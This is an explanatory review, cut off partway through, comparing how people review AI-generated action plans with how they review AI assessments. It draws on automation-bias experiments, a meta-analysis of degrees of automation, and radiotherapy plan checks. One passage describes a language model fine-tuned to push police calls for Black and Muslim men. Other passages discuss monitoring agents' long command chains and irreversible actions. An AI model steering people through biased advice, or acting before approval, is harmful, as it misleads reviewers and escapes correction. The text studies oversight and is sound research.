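# Human review of AI-generated action plans, compared with review of AI assessments

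## What does a reviewer have to check in a plan that is not there in an assessment?

In human review of AI, a person accepts, changes or rejects an AI system's output before it takes effect. This is one part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines more broadly as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce a system's risks, including by people who watch its average behaviour over weeks. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Much of the thinking behind oversight comes from classifiers, which read an image or a file and return a label that a person decides whether to believe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines the standard models of oversight and notes that their designers assumed this kind of system. Many newer systems, however, propose actions.

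An *assessment* is an AI output that states what is the case, such as a label, a score or a diagnosis. A *plan* is an AI output that proposes actions for someone or something to carry out, such as a treatment plan, a surgical trajectory, a flight route, a list of steps or a change to a program. The *reviewer* is the person who has to accept, change or reject the output.

Cancer care uses both AI assessments and AI-generated plans. One program examines a scan and marks the tumour. Another uses the scan, the marked tumour and the doctor's prescription to propose a radiation treatment plan, which specifies the beam directions, type of beam, dose and number of sessions. A radiologist might review the marked tumour, while a medical physicist and a radiation oncologist review the treatment plan.

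### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the usual framework for describing such systems. It divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. In radiotherapy, scanning the patient belongs to the first stage, marking the tumour to the second, and proposing the irradiation to the third. The treatment machine then carries out the fourth by delivering the radiation.

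At each stage the machine may do a little of the work or all of it. For example, when it selects an action, it may offer several options, pick one and wait for approval, or pick one and go ahead unless a person vetoes it. The *degree of automation* is how much of the work, from gathering information to acting, the machine does for the person. One stage can be automated without the other. A doctor can design a treatment by hand after an automated diagnosis, and a program can plan the treatment of a tumour that a doctor outlined. The analysis stage produces assessments and the selection stage produces plans. In laboratory experiments, going from automated analysis to automated selection is associated with worse human performance when the machine fails.

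The line between an assessment and a plan is blurry. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on who owns a decision made with AI's help, gives the example of a program that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous. A doctor who believes the label could still remove the mole, monitor it or leave it alone. But a clinic that removes every mole the program flags has in effect turned the label into an instruction. Zeiser also describes a neural network that predicts which therapy other clinicians would choose for a breast cancer patient. Its output is strictly a forecast about clinicians, but doctors can read the probabilities as recommendation scores.

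Plans also contain assessments. A radiotherapy plan relies on an outline of the tumour and the organs around it, and if the outline is wrong, the beams will hit the wrong tissue. The plan's reviewer therefore has to check whether the tumour is where it is marked, as a radiologist would, and answer other questions as well.

### What the plan adds

A plan has many parts, and a reviewer has to check that they fit together. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets out the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's minimum standards for reviewing radiotherapy plans. Under these standards, the prescription alone should give the site and side of the body, the technique, the type and energy of the beam, the dose per session, the number of sessions and the total dose. Some of these must agree arithmetically. For example, 30 sessions of 2 gray (the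 unit of absorbed radiation) must total 60 gray. Other details are acceptable separately but dangerous together. A high-energy beam may suit one patient but be dangerous for another who has a cardiac device. The hospital program described in *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) checks for this combination, among many other things.

A plan also has *premises*, things it takes as given, which may not appear in it. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022) reports how ten physicists at a New York hospital group identified which step in their own department would catch each of 46 high-risk errors in radiotherapy planning. They found five without an adequate check, and three of the five concerned pregnancy, pacemakers and earlier radiation treatment. Records of earlier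 treatment may be lost or held at a hospital abroad. A plan drawn up without them can be correct in every visible detail even though the patient's spinal cord has already received most of the dose it can tolerate.

Assessments also rest on premises, such as the radiologist's assumption that the scan belongs to the right patient. But most of the evidence for or against a tumour mark is in the scan on the screen, while the evidence against a plan may be in records that are not on the screen. This limits how much software can help the reviewer. Xu and colleagues note that, for most checks on the patient's history and the preparatory scan, an AAPM task group expected software to confirm at most that a document exists, not that its contents are right. Their own developers, however, judged that software could fully handle 35 of the 71 items the task group had rated as less than fully automatable.

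A reviewer has to check whether a plan is missing any steps. Some treatments, for example, call for a bolus, a layer of tissue-like material on the skin that raises the radiation dose near the surface. Riegel and colleagues count 21 reports over two years of omitted treatment devices such as this one. Programs that mark tumours can also make serious omissions, such as leaving a second tumour unmarked, but the radiologist can search the whole image for it. To find a missing step in a plan, the reviewer needs a list of what the plan should contain, either on paper or from memory.

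There is also usually no single right plan. A spot on a scan either is a tumour or is not, even if doctors disagree about its exact edge, but two radiotherapy plans can use different beam angles and both serve the patient well. A third can be safe but worse than it needed to be. A reviewer who changes a plan may therefore be correcting an error, improving an adequate plan, or replacing one good plan with another.

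Choosing between acceptable plans often means choosing which goals to prioritise. For example, more dose at the edge of a prostate tumour can mean more dose to the bladder beside it. Xia and colleagues say that when a planner cannot meet all the clinical goals, the planner and the radiation oncologist should agree on a reasonable compromise and document it. Planning software may already have made such a compromise before any reviewer sees the plan.

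Zeiser argues from cases like this that a system has to make value judgements to recommend what to do. It has to presuppose an aim, a set of suitable means, and some way of weighing drawbacks and side-effects against the aim. These judgements may differ from those of the person who approves the recommendation, so a system can have all its facts right and still recommend something the reviewer would reject on reflection. In medicine people largely share the aim of restoring health, as Zeiser grants, but they disagree about side-effects, and near the end of life they may disagree about the aim itself.

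There is an obvious reply, which Zeiser also makes: assessments are not free of values either. Someone had to decide what the tumour-marking program should look for and whose scans to train it on. That seems right, and it makes the contrast one of degree. It remains a large one for the reviewer's purposes. The radiologist can hold a mark against the image, whatever values went into the program. There is nothing comparable to hold a trade-off against, except the wishes of the patient and the judgement of the doctor. (Zeiser's own concern is whether the decision still belongs to the human, which is a separate matter from whether it contains an error.)

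Finally, some effects of a plan show only when someone carries it out. A course of radiotherapy can last weeks, during which the patient may lose weight or lie differently on the couch. The difficulty is greater with AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and choose their own tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, because the purpose of an agent is to work without step-by-step instructions. The paper concludes that people have to judge some of an agent's actions as they happen.

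### The arithmetic of many parts

Suppose a plan has 20 elements and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, so about 18% of such plans contain at least one error. To cut that share to 1%, each element would have to be right about 99.95% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent. One wrong premise, such as an outdated scan, can spoil a dozen elements at once. The share of faulty plans could range from 1%, if all the errors fell in the same few badly flawed plans, to 20%, if no plan had more than one error. The 18% figure is near the top of that range. It also leaves out faults in how elements combine, which could occur in any of the 190 pairs that 20 elements make.

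By the same calculation, a reviewer who wrongly queries one sound element in a hundred will query 18% of the plans that have nothing wrong with them, again assuming that the errors are independent.

Twenty is modest compared with the 151 items that the AAPM task group proposed for the first check of an ordinary radiotherapy plan. Xu and colleagues asked eight physicists how long it would take to check the full list by hand for the more complex kinds of plan. Their answers ranged from about 37 minutes to about three hours, with a median of 73 minutes. The physicists estimated these times rather than measuring them, and the estimates are too low because they left out items that the physicists considered impractical to check by hand.

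Errors in plans could be easier or harder for reviewers to catch than errors in assessments. A plan has more parts, so an error may be harder to find, but it may also contradict another part of the plan. In a radiotherapy plan, a wrong number of sessions is inconsistent with the total dose, whereas a wrong mark on a scan can be checked only against the image. An experienced physicist may notice at once that a plan looks odd, or may approve a bad plan because it looks normal. Finding out whether reviewers fail differently with plans requires counting their mistakes.

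### Two kinds of mistake

A *miss* is a faulty output that the reviewer accepts. A *false alarm* is a sound output that the reviewer flags, changes or rejects. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer catches, and *specificity* is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer accepts. If a physicist reviews 100 plans, 10 of them faulty, and stops 7 faulty plans and 9 sound ones, sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 90%, but 9 of the 16 stopped plans were sound.

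Both figures matter, because anyone can reach a sensitivity of 100% by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test which scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. The paper borrows its remedy from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell faulty from sound from how readily the person raises an objection. With $H$ for the share of errors caught, $F$ for the share of sound items flagged, and $z$ for the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve,

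$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The first quantity measures discrimination. The second, the criterion, measures how much evidence the person wants before objecting. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of sound items has a $d'$ of 1.68 and a criterion of 0. One who catches 95% but flags half of the sound items has a $d'$ of 1.64 and a criterion of −0.82. On errors caught, the second reviewer looks far better, but the real difference is in readiness to object. (Confusingly, signal detection theory uses the word "sensitivity" for $d'$.)

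The formula needs a correction when each plan contains few errors. A reviewer who finds both of two errors has a hit rate of 1, for which $z$ is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the hits and one to the number of errors, so two out of two becomes 2.5 out of 3.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework for oversight in general. They observe that applying it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Plans raise a similar problem, because someone has to decide which plans count as faulty before scoring a reviewer, and that is partly a matter of opinion when several answers are acceptable. The score also depends on whether one counts whole plans or their elements. A physicist who rejects a plan because of a harmless beam angle, and never notices the wrong dose,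 has caught a faulty plan if one counts plans, but has made a miss and a false alarm if one counts elements.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that two designs of decision aid can produce equal performance while shifting how much evidence people demand, so overall accuracy can hide the difference. It also reports that expertise in the subject does not protect against this shift.

One possible cause of these mistakes is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong direction from the machine. A radiologist makes an error of omission by overlooking a tumour that the program left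 unmarked, and an error of commission by accepting a mark on healthy tissue. A physicist reviewing a treatment plan can make both errors in one document, by approving a wrong beam and failing to notice a missing bolus. Not every miss comes from automation bias, however. A physicist who missed a fault for lack of time or the patient's old records would have missed it in a colleague's plan too.

### Before, during and after

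The radiologist has one natural moment to act, when the mark appears. A plan can be reviewed before anyone carries it out, while the work is under way, or after it is finished. Radiotherapy uses all three. Xia and colleagues call for a review of every new plan, a further check at least once in every five sessions, and another when treatment ends. Most of the high-risk failure modes concern the first of these reviews. The AAPM task group counted 112 for the initial review of ordinary photon and electron treatments, and 55 for the weekly and final reviews together.

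Before an agent acts, the reviewer can still prevent any of the planned actions but sees only what the planner intends. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves an agent's outline cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. If the outline includes deleting old backups, for example, a wrong folder name may appear only in the command itself. Developers can do more at this stage than approve a plan. The 17 interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent, in addition to monitoring it and reviewing its results. They were experienced, frequent users, and 12 worked at the researchers' own company, so oversight elsewhere may well be less thorough.

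The commands are visible during the work, but there may be hundreds of them and only one that matters. The monitor also needs some signal to tell a bad action from a merely unusual one, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is.

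After a plan is carried out, the reviewer can inspect what the agent or machine actually produced, but how much that helps depends on whether anyone can undo it. The final review of a course of radiotherapy may show that the delivered dose differed from the prescription, but by then the patient has received it. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange notification, not control. In software, the reviewer can often inspect finished work before it takes effect. In a pull request, for example, the agent submits code changes for a reviewer to read before anyone merges them into the program that people use.

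## Do people defer more to a recommended action than to an assessment?

Reviewers often accept wrong assessments, and some of the clearest measurements of how often come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. This rating was right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

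| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the risk of cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion* warns against applying these percentages directly to clinics, because the AI system was simulated. The system was also wrong in 30% of the later cases. Every image came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the radiologists would have rated the same images without one. They may have been less accurate with wrong suggestions partly because right suggestions improved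 their accuracy on the other images.

A smaller study by a team at the University of Nottingham does include unaided readings. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten readers first worked alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less. On healthy breasts that the tool wrongly marked, however, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false marks. Both changes would also occur if the tool made readers less willing to recall any patient for more tests. Either way, the harm came where the tool failed to mark a cancer, which is worrying for plans because nothing marks a missing step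 either.

Doctors taught about the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by it. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the loss came entirely from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points per faulty case.

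Both groups worked with AI, so the trial does not show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice. The score also covered the quality of the next diagnostic steps the physicians proposed, which are actions, so it does not measure errors of assessment alone.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy on 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light that the researchers had derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone. A traffic light suits a single diagnosis because there is only one main thing to doubt. With a plan of many parts, a reviewer could see from the light that something might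 be wrong but would still have to find it.

### The same advice as a flag and as a recommendation

None of these studies gave a comparison group a recommended action in place of an assessment. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) came close in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They had 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and the participant had to choose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or Black, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

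One group decided without AI. The other four received advice from a language model, which was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest the police for Black and Muslim men. (Fine-tuning the model on 2,000 short sentences was enough to bias it.) The advice was either a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

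Participants without AI showed no detectable bias. Among clinicians who saw the biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For non-experts, the corresponding odds ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. When participants saw biased flags instead of recommendations, none of the four odds ratios differed reliably from 1.

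Adam and colleagues also estimated how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that a participant would call them:

| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

If someone would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, a ratio of 2.82 raises that to about 55%, and a ratio of 1.57 raises it to about 40%.

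The table is the strongest evidence in the experiment. The difference between recommendations and flags is well beyond chance in three of the four comparisons and borderline for clinicians with the unbiased model, according to a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals. The evidence that flags prevented racial bias is weaker. For clinicians judging Black men, the 95% confidence interval is 1.06 to 2.25 with biased recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with biased flags. These intervals overlap so much that the true effects could be the same.

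The flag was a weaker prompt than the recommendation, so the results don't establish that people defer more to actions than to assessments. Recommendations covered both police and medical help, while the flag appeared only when the model's output favoured the police. A flag is also easier to overrule. Someone can agree that there is a risk of violence, think it small, and send an ambulance, whereas someone who sends an ambulance after reading a recommendation to call the police has to reject the recommendation.

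The non-experts hardly responded to flags, even when the model was unbiased. The flags protected them from bad advice, but they also lost any good advice. This looks more like ignoring the model than reviewing its output. Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags but not to the biased model's, which is what a designer would want. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model called for. But the gap between the clinicians' ratios, 1.57 for the unbiased model and 0.87 for the biased one, is on the edge of what chance could produce.

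### Wrong advice in a cockpit and a control room

An older experiment with pilots found a similar pattern in a task where a wrong action could crash an aircraft. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and nine had a command display that also recommended how to respond.

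Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, the pilots did worse than those with no aid. The drop in performance was larger with the command display, and also when the pilots did not know the type of icing. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain that the pilots mostly erred by following the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

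Each group had only nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The command display also gave pilots more information than the status display, so the study compared an assessment alone with an assessment plus a recommended action. This is close to how reviewers receive real plans, though, since a radiotherapy plan also comes with an outline of the tumour.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found much the same in 2007 in a simulated military command task. They compared an aid that only organised information with three aids that gave increasing help with the decision. According to Manzey and colleagues, all the aids improved decisions when their information or advice was right. When it was wrong, people were less accurate than those working alone, and accuracy fell most with the aid that recommended one best decision.

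In their experiment, Manzey and colleagues did not find that people defer more to a recommended action than to an assessment. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a part such as an oxygen valve failed, the students had to work out the fault from gauges and graphs, order the right repair, and keep the air within safe limits during the one-minute repair. The researchers split the students into four groups of 14. The first group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, the third had one that also listed what to do, and the fourth had one that also carried out the listed actions once the student confirmed.

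The researchers warned all the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong. Six of the 14 students who were given only a diagnosis followed the wrong one, as did seven of those who were also given a list of actions and five of those whose aid carried out the actions automatically. Thirteen of the 14 students who worked by hand identified that fault correctly.

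The students therefore deferred a great deal, but a recommended action made no detectable difference. However, groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. More importantly, the aid made the same diagnostic mistake in all three conditions, so the experiment tested whether people become less critical of an assessment when actions come with it, not whether they would notice a bad list of actions under a correct diagnosis.

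Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Students who caught the error slowed down over the readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it read them at their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues looked at this more closely in a second experiment with 88 students, using only the most automated aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had skipped necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. A log showing that a reviewer opened every page of a plan would not reveal this failure.

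In the second experiment, half of the students saw the aid fail once at the start. Two of those 44 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the longer sessions, the students who had seen a failure slowly regained their trust in the aid over the next 15 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking more thoroughly than the others.

Automatic action did affect how people checked. In the first experiment, the students whose aid would carry out the repair took about 21 seconds to identify a fault, compared with 28 seconds in the other two aided groups. On the most complex faults, they tended to skip the test interventions that would have shown whether the diagnosis was right. This could be because approving quickly saved them work. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) on nearly the same task, the most automated aid acted after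 a fixed delay unless the person vetoed it, so approving quickly had no benefit. People with that aid spent more time checking than people who had to carry out the actions themselves. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make the earlier result hard to interpret.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Experiments this small will often disagree by chance. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis to look for the overall pattern. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

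Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. An aid ranked higher if it covered a later stage (the four stages run from acquiring information to acting) or did more of the work within a stage. They then ranked the same conditions by results, such as performance or workload, and gave tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly.

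They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of conditions. If $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n - t_a)(n - t_r)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $t_a$ the number tied on automation and $t_r$ the number tied on results. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and people do equally well with the two simpler ones but worse with the most automated. There are three pairs. Two are in opposite orders and one is tied on results, so $\tau = -2/\sqrt{3 \times 2} \approx -0.816$. A value of 1 means that results always rise with automation, and −1 that they always fall.

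Onnasch and colleagues then averaged the taus across experiments:

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance, while the aid works | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after the aid breaks down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is doing. The first three averages were statistically significant, though the one for situation awareness only barely, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. More automation was thus associated with better work while the aid functioned and worse work after it stopped. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder.

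The averages measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how much worse people became. An experiment with two conditions scores −1 if the difference between them is significant, however small or large it is.

The finding most relevant to plans comes from six experiments in which some aids only analysed information and others also selected an action. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. They explain that people stay aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, much as they remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them. They recommend leaving people some part in selecting and carrying out actions wherever those people may have to take over.

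The figure of −0.90 rests on only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's group, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. One of the two is the life-support experiment, which scored −0.816 and has exactly the pattern in the example above. Students who had received a diagnosis alone and students who had also received a list of actions both improved at stabilising the system by hand. Only those whose aid had carried out the actions got slightly worse. The loss therefore appeared between selecting an action and carrying it out, one stage later than the boundary Onnasch and colleagues propose.

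A breakdown also differs from a plausible but wrong plan because people know when an aid has stopped working and that they must do the job without it. When an aid proposes a wrong plan, they get no warning that they need to step in. A physicist might spot a wrong dose despite having lost the ability to design a treatment by hand, or miss it despite being very good at designing treatments.

The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, so those cases can affect only the situation awareness figure (−0.294). The breakdown figure does not include the losses under wrong advice reported by Sarter and Schroeder and by Rovira and colleagues. Those two experiments are better evidence about the review of plans than the average is.

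### The objection from the nuclear control room

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) tested for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear operators. Whole crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a power plant's control room, using a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system either manually or with one of three degrees of automation.

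The predicted harm did not appear. Situation awareness rose with automation, and neither workload nor performance during a failure changed as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". This fits the preference they stated in an earlier exchange for building knowledge from prototypes and realistic simulators rather than mainly from models of doubtful predictive value.

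Three of the meta-analysis's four authors replied the same year, with five criticisms, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). The most important is that a valve in the simulated plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. An aid that keeps working could well make people better at dealing with faults. To test the lumberjack effect, the procedure system would have had to disappear or make a mistake, such as suggesting a wrong step.

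They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. It had eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the lumberjack pattern, a result that Wickens and colleagues thought had been dismissed too easily.

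In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied to each criticism, accused their critics of a misrepresentation, and repeated their warning to designers that the effect lacks evidence in complex work.

The first criticism seems right about the review of plans. The operators never had to judge a faulty procedure, so their performance is weak evidence of whether they would catch one. But Jamieson and Skraaning are also right that the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes mostly from students doing simplified tasks. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings and call the question open.

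Expertise could make reviewers less likely to defer, or more likely. Licensed operators know their plant and may notice a step that makes no sense, but they also work with systems that are right far more often than a laboratory aid, which gives them less reason to check. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors, but the clinicians in Adam and colleagues' experiment followed biased recommendations nearly as readily as the non-experts. That comparison may understate how much expertise can help, because clinicians are not experts in deciding when to call the police.

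### Making decisions and making things

Much more research compares different kinds of tasks, though not assessments with plans. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, such as classifying an image. The combination did significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as a text, than in decision tasks.

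This result is weak evidence that people handle AI-generated plans better than AI assessments, even though a plan is something that someone creates. In creation tasks, people typically worked on the product with the AI and could rewrite whatever they disliked. A reviewer with a finished plan and a deadline is closer to someone making a decision. Vaccaro and colleagues also counted a choice between a few possible actions as a decision, so their distinction between decision and creation tasks does not match the one between assessments and plans. Only about a tenth of their results came from creation tasks.

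Another problem is that their measure does not separate misses from false alarms. They asked whether the team outperformed its better member, and a team can fall short of that either by accepting bad outputs or by making good ones worse.

### One action or many

The direct comparisons give moderate support to the idea that people defer more to a machine's recommended action than to its assessment. Adam and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues all found this effect, in three quite different tasks. Manzey and colleagues did not, but their groups were small and the error they introduced was in the diagnosis. The effect probably depends on how easily people can disagree with the advice and how much work they save by approving it.

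Almost all of this evidence concerns a single choice. The crisis-line participants had two options, and the pilots had to respond correctly to one kind of ice. Someone who doubts a recommendation like that can compare it with the alternative, but doubting a treatment plan means having to find which of its many elements is wrong. These experiments don't show how agreeing with most of a plan affects that search.

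None of the experiments that compare assessments with recommended actions gave people a long plan with a correct diagnosis, many sound steps and one bad one, although hospital physicists routinely face such plans. Two of the experiments used longer sequences of actions. In the life-support experiment, the listed actions were wrong only because the diagnosis was wrong. In the nuclear simulator, the procedures had many steps, but the researchers did not tamper with any of them. Early experiments on flight rerouting come closer, since a route has several parts and can be poor without being absurd.

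## How often do experts catch errors in radiotherapy plans?

Radiotherapy is one of the few fields where researchers have counted the errors that experts miss in plans with many parts. People made most of the plans in the older studies, so those results show how well experts review plans in general. Newer studies use plans that software produced from start to finish.

### From scan to treatment

A course of radiotherapy starts with a CT scan of the patient in the position they will be treated in. On each slice of the scan, someone draws outlines, called *contours*, around the tumour and the nearby organs that need protection. The radiation oncologist, the physician in charge, decides which tissue to treat and prescribes the dose. The *clinical target volume* includes the visible tumour and any surrounding tissue where cancer cells may have spread without being visible. Because organs move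 and patients lie slightly differently each time, the team adds a safety margin of a few millimetres on every side. The beams have to cover all of this enlarged shape, called the *planning target volume*.

In the next step, optimisation, a planner enters goals, such as at least 57 gray to 98% of the planning target and a limit on the dose to the rectum, and software searches for beam shapes and strengths that meet them. Clinicians judge the result largely from a dose-volume histogram. This graph reduces the three-dimensional pattern of dose to one curve for each structure, showing how much of the structure receives how much radiation (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023, *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*).

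The oncologist reviews the finished plan, a medical physicist checks its quality and technical details, and the radiation therapists who operate the machine check it again before turning on the beam. Many departments also hold *chart rounds*, regular meetings where physicians review one another's cases. The physicist has a lot to check. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* (Lack, Liang and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate of about 270 steps between the first consultation and treatment, roughly 100 of them in planning.

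Software now does much of the contouring and planning. AI programs draw the contours, which people then correct. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* (2025), correcting them took a median of 17 minutes for a head and neck patient, compared with 55 minutes to draw them by hand. Other programs produce the plan. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (2026) describes a hospital that had used automated planning for 1,000 consecutive head and neck patients. In *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (2026), a deep-learning system drafted 78 proton plans and planners refined them. The refined plans all met the clinic's criteria. Some systems do both tasks, so people supply only the scan, the prescription and the margins, and then review the result.

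### What physicists catch

An early study, *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)* (Ford et al., 2012), used incident reports to estimate how well common checks detect errors. Staff at two academic clinics had reported 4,407 incidents between 2007 and 2010, none of which had harmed a patient. The researchers took the 292 with the most serious potential, added 30 minor ones at random, and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each. The physicist's review of the plan could have detected 63% of incidents, while every other check scored below 50%. A combination of seven checks could have detected 97%, and adding more did not raise that figure.

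These percentages are the shares of errors that the checks could have caught if everyone had carried them out perfectly. Later papers sometimes treat them as the shares that people actually caught. For example, *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) cites 63% as the share of errors that physics review detects.

The share that physicists catch in practice seems to be lower. In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) examined 356 potentially severe near misses at one institution that arose before the physics review. They judged that the review could have detected 180 of them, about half. Of these, 125 went through the review, and physicists caught 47 of them (38%).

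Incident reports can understate or overstate the share of errors that review catches. They understate it when physicists correct errors on the spot without reporting them, and overstate it when they omit errors that nobody noticed.

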